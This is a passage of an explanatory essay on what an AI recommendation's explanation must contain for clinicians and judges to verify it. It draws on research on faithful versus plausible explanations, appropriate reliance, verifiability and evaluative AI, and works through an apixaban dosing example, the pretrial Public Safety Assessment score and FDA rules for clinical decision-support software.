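# What an explanation must contain for a clinician or judge to check an AI recommendation

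## Who checks a machine's recommendation, and what counts as a successful check?

Decision-support systems are computer programs that propose an answer to a professional question and leave the decision to a person. The answer may be a diagnosis or drug dose in a hospital, or a set of bail conditions or a draft ruling in a court. The answer for a single case is a *recommendation*, and the clinician or judge who must accept, change or reject it is the *reviewer*. Many systems also explain why they gave one answer rather than another, which is intended to help the reviewer catch wrong recommendations.

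Such systems are now ordinary tools in medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians, over 80% of respondents used AI in their professional work, double the share in 2023. Much of that use was for paperwork, though nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes how 950,000 US clinicians used OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with AI. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and another 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a wrong answer unaided.

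Judges use AI less often. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Because so few replied, judges interested in AI may be over-represented.

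The person who signs a decision is responsible for it. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and requires them to read the underlying documents themselves. It also advises them against using AI tools to find new information they cannot verify. Judges can follow this advice only if they can tell which information they can verify, and that depends heavily on the type of system.

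### Four kinds of system

A *rule-based program* applies if-then rules that people wrote, such as "if the patient's kidney function is below a certain level, halve the dose." Anyone with access to the rules can trace which ones the program applied.

A *risk score* turns a few facts about a person into a number. For a defendant awaiting trial, age and earlier arrests might each add points, and the total corresponds to an estimated chance of missing a court date. Statisticians usually set the points by fitting them to past cases. Some scores can be worked out on paper, but others are too long for that or are kept secret.

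An *image classifier* sorts pictures into categories, such as photographs of moles into benign and malignant. It has learned to do so from many labelled examples, and what it has learned is stored as a very large number of numerical settings rather than a list of rules that someone could consult.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describes a *language model* as a model that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model writes both its recommendation and its explanation in fluent prose, so a reader can easily take the explanation for a record of how the model reached the recommendation.

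### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

An explanation can convince its reader and still be false about the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible.

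A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate step after the output, for a model that nobody can read directly. The alternative is to design a model that people can read from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting such designs without checking them. For example, researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation. These are numbers inside a language model that appear to show which words it drew on, but later work cast doubt on whether they faithfully reflect how the model reached its output.

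An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a classifier calls a mole malignant because the photograph contains a ruler, since dermatologists are more likely to measure moles that worry them. A second program, trained on dermatologists' explanations, then adds a sentence about an irregular border and uneven colour. A dermatologist would find the sentence convincing, although it has nothing to do with the ruler. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such generators as built for plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. They think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be at their worst in court, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending could believe that its explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning.

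Reading an explanation more carefully doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure only plausibility. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, even though every highlight was a false statement about the model.

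*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but useless to a reviewer. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. A printout of every weight in a large linear model shows exactly how it works, but no clinician could use it to decide whether the answer for a particular patient is correct. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation is *verifiable*, meaning that it lets the reviewer tell whether the recommendation is right with less work than solving the case alone.

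Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong about some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation "will likely never be found", and prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of cases.

### Checking a case and examining a system

A printout of a model's weights is useless to a clinician at the bedside, but an engineer might learn a good deal from it. Similarly, a developer who looks at a thousand photographs and sees that a mole classifier keeps responding to rulers has found a serious fault and can retrain the model. A dermatologist who learns that the classifier responded to a ruler in one photograph has reason to ignore the recommendation, but still doesn't know whether the mole is malignant.

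For this reason, Fok and Weld limit their argument to advice on individual cases, and suggest that explanations may do better at debugging, at audits and at helping people discover new patterns. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (2021) lists specialized methods for debugging, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement), bias detection and recourse (showing a rejected applicant what to change to get a different answer). The audience also matters. According to *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, a developer may want to inspect the data or the structure of the model, while an expert in the field asks whether a prediction fits existing knowledge in the field, and the person affected asks why they got that result.

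Auditors and regulators can run a system on many cases with known answers and take weeks over it. They can approve a system that is wrong one time in twenty, if that is good enough for its purpose. A clinician or judge reviewing a recommendation has one patient or defendant, perhaps a few minutes, and no known answer to compare it with, and has to work out whether the system is wrong in this case. Evidence that an explanation helps engineers find faults is therefore weak evidence that it helps a clinician on a ward.

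### Counting good and bad changes of mind

A reviewer can err by following a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or by rejecting a right one (under-reliance). To measure these errors, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have the reviewer answer each case twice, once alone and once after seeing the recommendation. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the system would have given the same answer unaided.

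Schemmer and colleagues then set aside every case in which the reviewer's first answer and the recommendation were the same, and calculate two rates from the rest:

- **Adoption rate**: of the cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the system right, the share in which the reviewer switched to the system's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance, or RAIR.
- **Resistance rate**: of the cases where the reviewer was first right and the system wrong, the share in which the reviewer kept the right answer. Their name for it is relative self-reliance, or RSR.

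Both run from 0 to 100%, and a perfect check would score 100% on each.

An invented example shows why measuring a successful check takes two numbers. A reviewer judges 100 cases. In 20 of them, the system is right and the reviewer's first answer is wrong. The reviewer switches to the right answer in 15 of those 20, an adoption rate of 75%. In 10 other cases, the system is wrong and the reviewer's first answer is right. The reviewer keeps the right answer in 4 of those 10, a resistance rate of 40%. Overall, the reviewer gains 15 right answers and loses 6, so accuracy rises by 9 percentage points.

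Suppose that in the other 70 cases the reviewer and the system are both right in 60 and both wrong in 10, and the reviewer keeps the same answers. Working alone, the reviewer would then be right in 70 cases overall and the system in 80. The table compares this reviewer with three others who start from the same first answers.

| Reviewer | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
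|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 75% | 40% | 6 | 79% |
| A cautious reviewer, who switches in 9 of the 20 cases and never gives up a right answer | 45% | 100% | 0 | 79% |
| A reviewer who accepts every recommendation | 100% | 0% | 10 | 80% |
| A perfect check | 100% | 100% | 0 | 90% |

The cautious reviewer and the reviewer in the example finish with the same accuracy, but one catches every wrong recommendation that would have replaced a right answer, while the other misses more than half. The reviewer who accepts everything does no checking and is more accurate than both. When the system is better on average than the person, people can raise their average accuracy by giving up the check, so average accuracy cannot show whether the check works.

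The example also falls short of *complementary performance*, in which human and system together do better than either alone. With the system's help, the reviewer reaches 79%, which is better than the reviewer alone but slightly worse than the system alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first alone and then with the answer of CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources and cites them. Over 736 decisions, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. Their adoption rate was 64.3% and their resistance rate 64.6%, so they were clearly not accepting everything, but they gave up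 a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. The resistance rate is based on only 48 decisions, with a confidence interval of 51% to 78%. Physicians with CORA did no better than CORA alone. The design also cannot rule out that some of the gain came from answering each question a second time.

Changing the explanation can raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher adoption rate than those who saw only feature attributions (scores for how much each input moved the output). But their resistance rate was lower than that of participants who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The direction is consistent with examples making the system more persuasive whether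 or not it was right.

There is still little research that separates the two kinds of error. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did rather than by how much they said they trusted the system. The studies used three competing definitions of appropriate reliance and had no agreed metric. In 20 of them, the participants were novices, who may miss a wrong recommendation simply because they don't know the subject, so the results are a weak guide to what a cardiologist or a judge would do.

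### When the right answer comes late or never

Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answer. In medicine, the answer often becomes known later, when a biopsy shows whether a mole was malignant or a culture grows the bacterium. A hospital can then count how often its clinicians followed wrong recommendations. Treatment decisions are harder to assess because nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on the other drug.

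Courts routinely lack the outcome needed to check a recommendation. If a judge releases a defendant, whether the defendant is later arrested gives some evidence about the risk, but if the judge detains the defendant, no one learns what would have happened. Even a known outcome can mislead. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail and get the same recommendation, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, following the system was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no reviewer could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the system could be expected to do better than the person. This standard is fairer to the reviewer, but the expectation usually has to be based on past cases whose outcomes are known.

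Many judicial decisions have no such record, because later events don't reveal whether a sentence was proportionate or a contract term unfair. An appeal court may disagree, but its ruling is another judgment. This is one reason the law in many countries requires judges to give reasons, which others can examine even when no outcome will settle the matter. To measure adoption and resistance rates for judges, a researcher must first choose a proxy for the right answer, such as rearrest or an expert panel's verdict, and any flaw in the proxy affects both rates.

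## What must an explanation contain for an error to show?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it makes the AI's recommendation easier to check. A reviewer who can't check recommendations can accept them all and do only as well as the system, or ignore them all and do only as well as a person working alone. Experience helps somewhat, because it teaches people when a system is likely to fail. Photographers, for example, know that a camera's automatic exposure can go wrong in snow, so they set it by hand there. But they learned this without any explanation from the camera, and Fok and Weld think explanations rarely add to such knowledge unless they let a person verify the answer.

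A reviewer who can tell when a system is right gains something even from a very poor system. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort pictures into 1,000 categories with a system that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations make it obvious when it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the system's answer when it is right and sorts the other 90% of pictures unaided. Avery's expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Blake, who is right half of the time alone, reaches 55% in the same way. These gains are small, but both people would be right only 10% of the time if they accepted every answer the system gave.

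### Mazes and certificates

The argument's main example is a maze. The system answers that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Anyone can trace the line, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. Without the line, they would have to search the maze for a path themselves.

Fok and Weld compare this to a well-known class of problems in computer science. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly even if it would take very long to find. One such problem is whether someone can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. For large networks, every known method can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of points. But anyone who has a finished colouring can check it by looking at each link once. (Computers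 solve mazes quickly, so for mazes the comparison is about human effort.)

The check works even if the system guessed the path, so faithfulness matters less here than it would to an engineer. However, a failed check doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. If the line runs through a wall, the explanation is bad, but the maze may still have a path that the system missed. Likewise, the ruler in the mole photograph discredited the recommendation but didn't show that the mole was harmless.

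A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system must say which is nearest. A line to one exit proves that someone can get there, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if the system drew the shortest path to each exit. Even then, they would have to trust that each line was the shortest. Many clinical questions are like this, because several treatments are possible and the doctor wants to know which is best.

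Most explanations in experiments are less like a path through a maze, which the reader can check by following it, and more like a list of what influenced the system. Highlighted text can be either. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlights give a credible reason for a wrong answer. The reader has to read the whole review to learn that the critic goes on to call the film terrible.

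A system can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. To avoid that mistake, the person has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation occasionally exposes a fatal flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they expect such cases to be rare.

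### Twenty-nine results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 published results, each for one task and one type of explanation. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of the 24, the human and system together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence in it, so the explanations had no clear benefit. In the remaining five results, they judged that the explanations did allow verification, and the human and system together outperformed either alone in all five.

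Two of the three ambiguous results come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as the participants, so that each had something to contribute. Human and system together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing the system's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, so accuracy changed little overall.

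The table has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results had appeared, which weakens it as a test. For example, two of the studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classified the one with written explanations as not allowing verification, and the one in which people could interact with the explanations as allowing it. That difference may well be real, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have classified the studies differently.

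One of the five successes, an experiment with a trivia quiz, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the experiments that did not show complementary performance, because the system outperformed top trivia players.

The most important limitation for clinicians and judges is the choice of tasks. The successes are a maze and four kinds of question answering, none of them clinical or judicial. The failures include an experiment on the treatment of sepsis and four on pretrial detention or reoffending. Because the successes and failures differ in both task and explanation, the table can't show whether better explanations would have helped with sepsis or whether no explanation could have. Fok and Weld lean towards the more pessimistic view that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation, and that chance limits verification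 further wherever the answer depends on what a person will do.

### When people bother to check

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change only its difficulty or the explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this with mazes, in five studies with 731 online participants. They start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the recommendation without checking. In their view, this is why earlier experiments often found that explanations had no effect. In one of these experiments, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation was a list of ingredients. To check the recommendation, they would have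 had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

Each participant had to say which of a maze's four exits was the true one. A simulated system recommended an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a path to the recommended exit, which went through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong. Seeing the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but reduced it in large mazes (50 by 50), which took a lot of work to solve alone.

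The form of the explanation also mattered. When Vasconcelos and colleagues gave the same path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right, up"), people followed more wrong recommendations than with a drawn line, and about as many as with no explanation. The written version contained the same information but took more work to check. People also followed fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

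In the most extreme version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and it is hard to imagine in practice, since a system that could detect its own illegal step could avoid it. But a separate program might detect and mark such steps.

Large mazes are hard only because they take long to search, but a diagnosis is often hard because two answers still look plausible when the clinician has all the facts. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this second kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and say which of five professions each person had. A system recommended an answer, and for about half of the participants it also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against that answer. The researchers measured how hard each biography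 was by how much people disagreed about it without help, on a scale from 0, when everyone chose the same profession, to 1, when the choices looked like random guesses.

With easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest, where the highlights may even have led people to accept more wrong recommendations. The overall trend was statistically significant, but when Zhang and colleagues compared the results with how people answered unaided, the differences within the easy, medium and hard groups were not.

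Explanations helped with hard mazes in one experiment but with easy biographies in the other, probably because only the maze explanations proved their answers. Anyone who knows what a wall is can check a path through a maze of any size. A highlighted word helps only a person who already has a good idea of the answer and can see that the word suggests the wrong one. Fok and Weld make a related point using research on group problem solving. For a correct answer to win over the group, the members who couldn't find it must know enough to recognize it. The question is therefore what an explanation must contain for a clinician or judge with ordinary professional knowledge to recognize a mistake.

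### The parts of an argument

Lawyers and doctors have always had to convince colleagues who can disagree with them. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), took legal argument as a model and divided everyday arguments into six parts. One of Toulmin's own examples concerns a man called Harry:

- The *claim* is that Harry is a British subject.
- The *data* are the facts behind it: Harry was born in Bermuda.
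- The *warrant* is the general rule that connects the two: people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.
- The *backing* is what supports the rule, in this case the nationality laws.
- The *qualifier* expresses how certain the claim is: Harry is "presumably" a British subject.
- The *rebuttal* lists exceptions: unless both parents were foreigners, say, or Harry has become an American.

Each part can be wrong even when the others are right. Harry may have been born somewhere else, or Parliament may have changed the law. A reader who sees only the claim and a vague reason ("because of Harry's background") can't check for either mistake.

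This scheme needs two additions to work for a machine's recommendation. The first is the step from the facts to the conclusion. Toulmin's example leaves it out because anyone can see that a man born in Bermuda falls under a rule about people born in Bermuda, but the step can go wrong when a rule has several thresholds or a score adds up nine factors. The second is the alternatives, because the scheme considers one claim at a time and a reviewer usually has to choose between options, as in the maze with three exits. With these additions, an explanation has seven parts, and each makes a different mistake visible.

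| Part of the explanation | In Toulmin's scheme | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The facts of the case, each with its source and date | Data | A value that is wrong, old or from another person's file |
| The rule or generalisation applied, with the cases it covers | Warrant | A rule meant for a different kind of case |
| The step from the facts to the conclusion | Not a separate part | A miscount, or a conclusion that doesn't follow |
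| The authority or validation behind the rule, with its date | Backing | A rule that is outdated, invented or untested on people like this one |
| The uncertainty | Qualifier | A guess that looks like a certainty |
| The exceptions, and any information the system lacked | Rebuttal | An overlooked exception or a gap in the record |
| The best alternative, with the evidence for it | Not a separate part | A better option that the system passed over |

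None of the experiments above tested such a list as a whole. The maze studies give a reason to keep it short, since every extra line takes effort to check and people may stop checking if there is too much. The parts help only a reviewer who can compare them with something else, such as the patient's chart or the text of the rule. Otherwise the reviewer can tell whether the explanation is consistent, but not whether it is true.

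### A dose of apixaban

Drug dosing is a good test case because its rules are public and exact. Doctors prescribe apixaban (sold as Eliquis) to prevent blood clots in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause serious bleeding.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the official instructions for the drug, known as its label. For most adults with atrial fibrillation, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, revised in April 2025, recommends 5 mg twice daily. The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two of these three conditions hold:

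- The patient is 80 or older.
- The patient weighs 60 kg or less.
- The patient's serum creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more. (Creatinine is a waste product, and a high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are working poorly.)

Suppose a system recommends 2.5 mg twice daily for a patient with atrial fibrillation who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.1. The recommendation is right, because the patient meets the conditions for age and weight. An explanation such as "lower dose because of age and kidney function" would sound convincing and be wrong, since 1.1 is below the threshold. A doctor who noticed this might reject a correct dose. A checkable explanation needs only a few more words:

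> The patient has atrial fibrillation, is 82 and weighed 58 kg this morning. Age and weight meet two of the three conditions for the lower dose in the FDA label of April 2025. Creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL yesterday, which does not meet the third. Today's medication list contains no drug that interacts with apixaban. If the patient weighed more than 60 kg, the dose would be 5 mg.

A doctor can compare this with the chart and the label in a minute or two. Changing one detail at a time shows what each part is for.

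**The input may be wrong.** Suppose the recorded weight is from a clinic visit two years ago, and the patient now weighs 66 kg. The patient now meets only the age condition, so the right dose is 5 mg, and a doctor who accepts the recommendation will give half that. The system has applied the correct rule correctly, so the only clue to the error is the date next to the weight, which would prompt the doctor to weigh the patient again.

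A system could apply a rule to the wrong condition. The two-of-three rule is for atrial fibrillation, but the patient might be taking apixaban to treat a blood clot in the leg. For that, the FDA recommends 10 mg twice daily for seven days and then 5 mg twice daily, so 2.5 mg would be far too little. A doctor can spot this error if the explanation says that the rule is for atrial fibrillation. The system could also choose the right rule and miscount, for instance by lowering the dose for an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has normal creatinine. If the explanation gives both the rule and the patient's facts, the doctor can see that the patient meets only one of the two criteria required.

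**An outdated rule.** The FDA label of August 2014 already contained the two-of-three rule, so a system that still used that version would get this patient's dose right. Other instructions have changed, and the 2025 revision lists changes to the sections on doses for children and on drug interactions. The antibiotic clarithromycin belongs to a group of drugs that raise the level of apixaban in the blood, and patients who take 2.5 mg of apixaban should generally avoid that group. But the current label makes an exception for clarithromycin, because the data suggest that the dose need not change. A system whose rules lacked the exception would advise against the antibiotic without good reason. Its facts would be right and its conclusion would follow from its rule, so the doctor would need the name and date of the source to see that the rule was out of date.

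**A missed interaction.** Suppose the patient also takes itraconazole, an antifungal drug from the same group, for which the label makes no exception. FDA advises halving the dose for patients who take 5 mg, and avoiding the combination for patients who already take 2.5 mg. Neither usual dose is therefore right for this patient, but the doctor couldn't tell that from their age, weight or creatinine. The doctor would notice the error if the explanation stated which medication list the system had checked, or that it had none. By contrast, St John's wort, a herbal remedy, makes apixaban less effective. Patients can buy it without a prescription, so it may not be in any record, and the explanation can only remind the doctor to ask the patient about it.

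The label also shows why an explanation must state uncertainty separately. The trials behind the label did not include patients on dialysis. In dialysis patients with atrial fibrillation, the usual doses produce about the same blood levels of the drug as in the main trial, but according to FDA, nobody knows whether they prevent strokes and cause bleeding to the same degree. If a system gave the same explanation for these patients as for anyone else, it would apply the rule correctly but omit how much weaker the evidence for it was.

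These checks show whether the dose agrees with the label, not whether this patient will avoid a stroke. Checking against the label is usually good enough for a doctor, because large trials support the label and it recommends a definite dose.

### A pretrial risk score

Courts in many parts of the United States use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The PSA calculates risk from nine factors, and its developers publish both the factors and the points assigned to them. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for the risk of a new violent offence.

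| Factor | Points for missing court | Points for new arrest | Points for new violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 for either kind of conviction, or both | 1 | 1 for either kind of conviction, or both |
| Earlier felony conviction | See row above | 1 | See row above |
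| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A published key converts the point totals into final scores. For missing court, 0 points give a score of 1, 1 point gives 2, 2 give 3, 3 or 4 give 4, 5 or 6 give 5, and 7 give 6. For a new arrest, 0 points give a score of 1, 1 or 2 give 2, 3 or 4 give 3, 5 or 6 give 4, 7 or 8 give 5, and anything higher gives 6. The warning flag appears at 4 points.

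Suppose a 30-year-old is under arrest for shoplifting, with no other charge pending. The defendant has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and, according to the report, missed two court dates in the past two years. On the scale for missing court, the conviction adds 1 point and the missed dates add 4, for a total of 5 points and a score of 5 out of 6. On the scale for a new arrest, they add 1 and 2, for a total of 3 points and a score of 3.

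The judge or the defence lawyer can check each of these facts against court records, and anyone can redo the sum. Suppose the records show that one of the missed dates was 26 months ago. The points for missing court then add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so that score falls to 4, and the score for a new arrest falls from 3 to 2. If the explanation had said only "high risk of failing to appear", they could not have seen the mistake from it.

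The judge still can't check the most important thing, whether this defendant will come back to court. The score rests on a statistical generalisation that a certain share of past defendants with similar records missed a court date. As with the two identical loan applications, either outcome can follow a correct score. A better explanation would not change this, because some of the facts that will decide whether the defendant returns haven't happened yet.

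The explanation still needs the other parts of the list. For the backing, a judge would want to know how often defendants with each score missed court in the judge's own county, and when that was last measured. The rate itself expresses the uncertainty, and is more useful than a number from 1 to 6. From "about a quarter of people with this score missed a date" (an invented figure), a judge can also see that three quarters did not. The missing information includes why someone missed a hearing, which the PSA does not consider. The defendant may have been in hospital, and a judge can hear about that in court.

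A recommendation about release also translates the score into conditions. Local officials decide which conditions go with which scores, and two counties can treat the same score differently. These officials are choosing how much risk to accept and how to respond to it, and no data on past defendants can prove that choice right. An explanation that doesn't separate the score from the conditions makes this policy choice look like a prediction.

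### Why this and not that

A doctor who asks why a system recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban probably wants to know why it doesn't recommend 5 mg. The computer scientist Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that most "why" questions ask why one thing happened and not another, even when they mention only one of the two. A *contrastive explanation* answers this kind of question, and needs to include only what makes the difference. Age alone would not have lowered the dose for the patient who weighs 58 kg, so the explanation can give just the weight, and the doctor has one fact to check.

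Contrastive explanations also have a weakness: they present only the evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives. Miller (2023) came to regard this as serious in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* If a system diagnoses pneumonia and a doctor asks why it isn't heart failure, a contrastive explanation might cite the patient's fever and leave out their swollen ankles, which point towards heart failure. The doctor learns why the system rejected heart failure, but not why it might be the right diagnosis.

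Miller therefore proposes that systems should often make no recommendation. Instead, the doctor names the diagnoses that seem possible, and the system shows the evidence for and against each. Miller calls this *evaluative AI* and argues that it fits how experts think, since they tend to come up with a few likely answers by intuition and then test them. When a system makes a recommendation, they have to explain its answer as well as the patient's symptoms. Miller recommends evaluative AI for high-stakes decisions that come up fairly rarely and leave time to think.

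Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how strongly each fact about a house supported each price range, with a quantity called the *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(fact, if it is false) ]

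If a fact is three times as common among expensive houses as among the rest, the ratio is 3 and the weight is positive, so the fact counts in favour of a high price. If it is less common among expensive houses, the weight is negative. Adding up the weights gives the total evidence for a hypothesis. (The sum is only correct if the facts are independent of each other within each price range. Otherwise it counts some of the evidence twice.)

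One group saw the system's recommendation with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the recommendation. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges, also without a recommendation. The system was wrong on six of the 12 houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the system when it was wrong | Disagreed with the system when it was right |
|---|---|---|
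| Recommendation with its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every option | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence for every option were also slightly better at judging how sure to be. Their average Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.27, against 0.29 for the group with recommendations (lower is better), and they took no longer. But hiding the recommendation may account for most of the fall in over-reliance, since it fell about as much in the group that saw evidence for only one option. With evidence for the other options as well, people rejected fewer right answers.

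Whether it is better to show evidence for every option depends on how accurate the system is. Compared with the group that saw recommendations, people who saw this evidence agreed with wrong answers 20.6 percentage points less often and disagreed with right ones 6.6 points more often. That trade-off is good when the system is wrong half the time. If the same rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 cases people would avoid about 21 more of the system's wrong answers but reject about 59 more of its right ones. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 76%, though it may be lower in practice because a person who avoids the system's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. Above that accuracy, a hospital might still prefer to show evidence for every option if the system's errors were much more dangerous than the doctors' own.

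Bansal and colleagues had found something similar on a small scale. In a pilot study with beer reviews, they highlighted words supporting the recommendation for one group of 50 people, and words on both sides for another. People who saw both kinds of highlights were less inclined to follow wrong recommendations, but their overall accuracy was lower. In the main experiments, the researchers showed the evidence for the alternative only when the system was unsure, and this was not significantly better than other explanations.

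Showing evidence for every option also doesn't protect people if the evidence is misleading. Le and colleagues repeated the task with 95 new participants, who wrote down their reasons. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant who saw the evidence for all three options chose medium. They couldn't find out where the weights came from or how often they misled. Backing would provide this information, though someone would have to work out how to present it to people who aren't statisticians.

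Medicine has a working tool but so far less evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a program that shows the evidence in a photograph for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. A doctor who knows that dense hair on the skin is unrelated to cancer could disregard that piece of evidence and keep the rest. But *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, points out that weighing evidence takes more mental effort, and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The participants who priced houses had six facts and three options to consider, whereas a doctor with a feverish patient may have dozens of test results and ten possible diagnoses.

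## What do medical regulators and the law on automated decisions require?

In the United States, it is partly a legal question whether a clinician can check a program's recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section removes some decision-support software from the legal category of medical devices, which the FDA regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

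- It doesn't process medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports the judgement of a healthcare professional, rather than replacing or directing it.
- Its developer intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

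A program that fails one of these criteria is still legal, but its manufacturer must follow the rules for medical devices, which often require FDA review before sale. A program that classifies photographs of moles is always a device because it analyses medical images, however good its explanations are.

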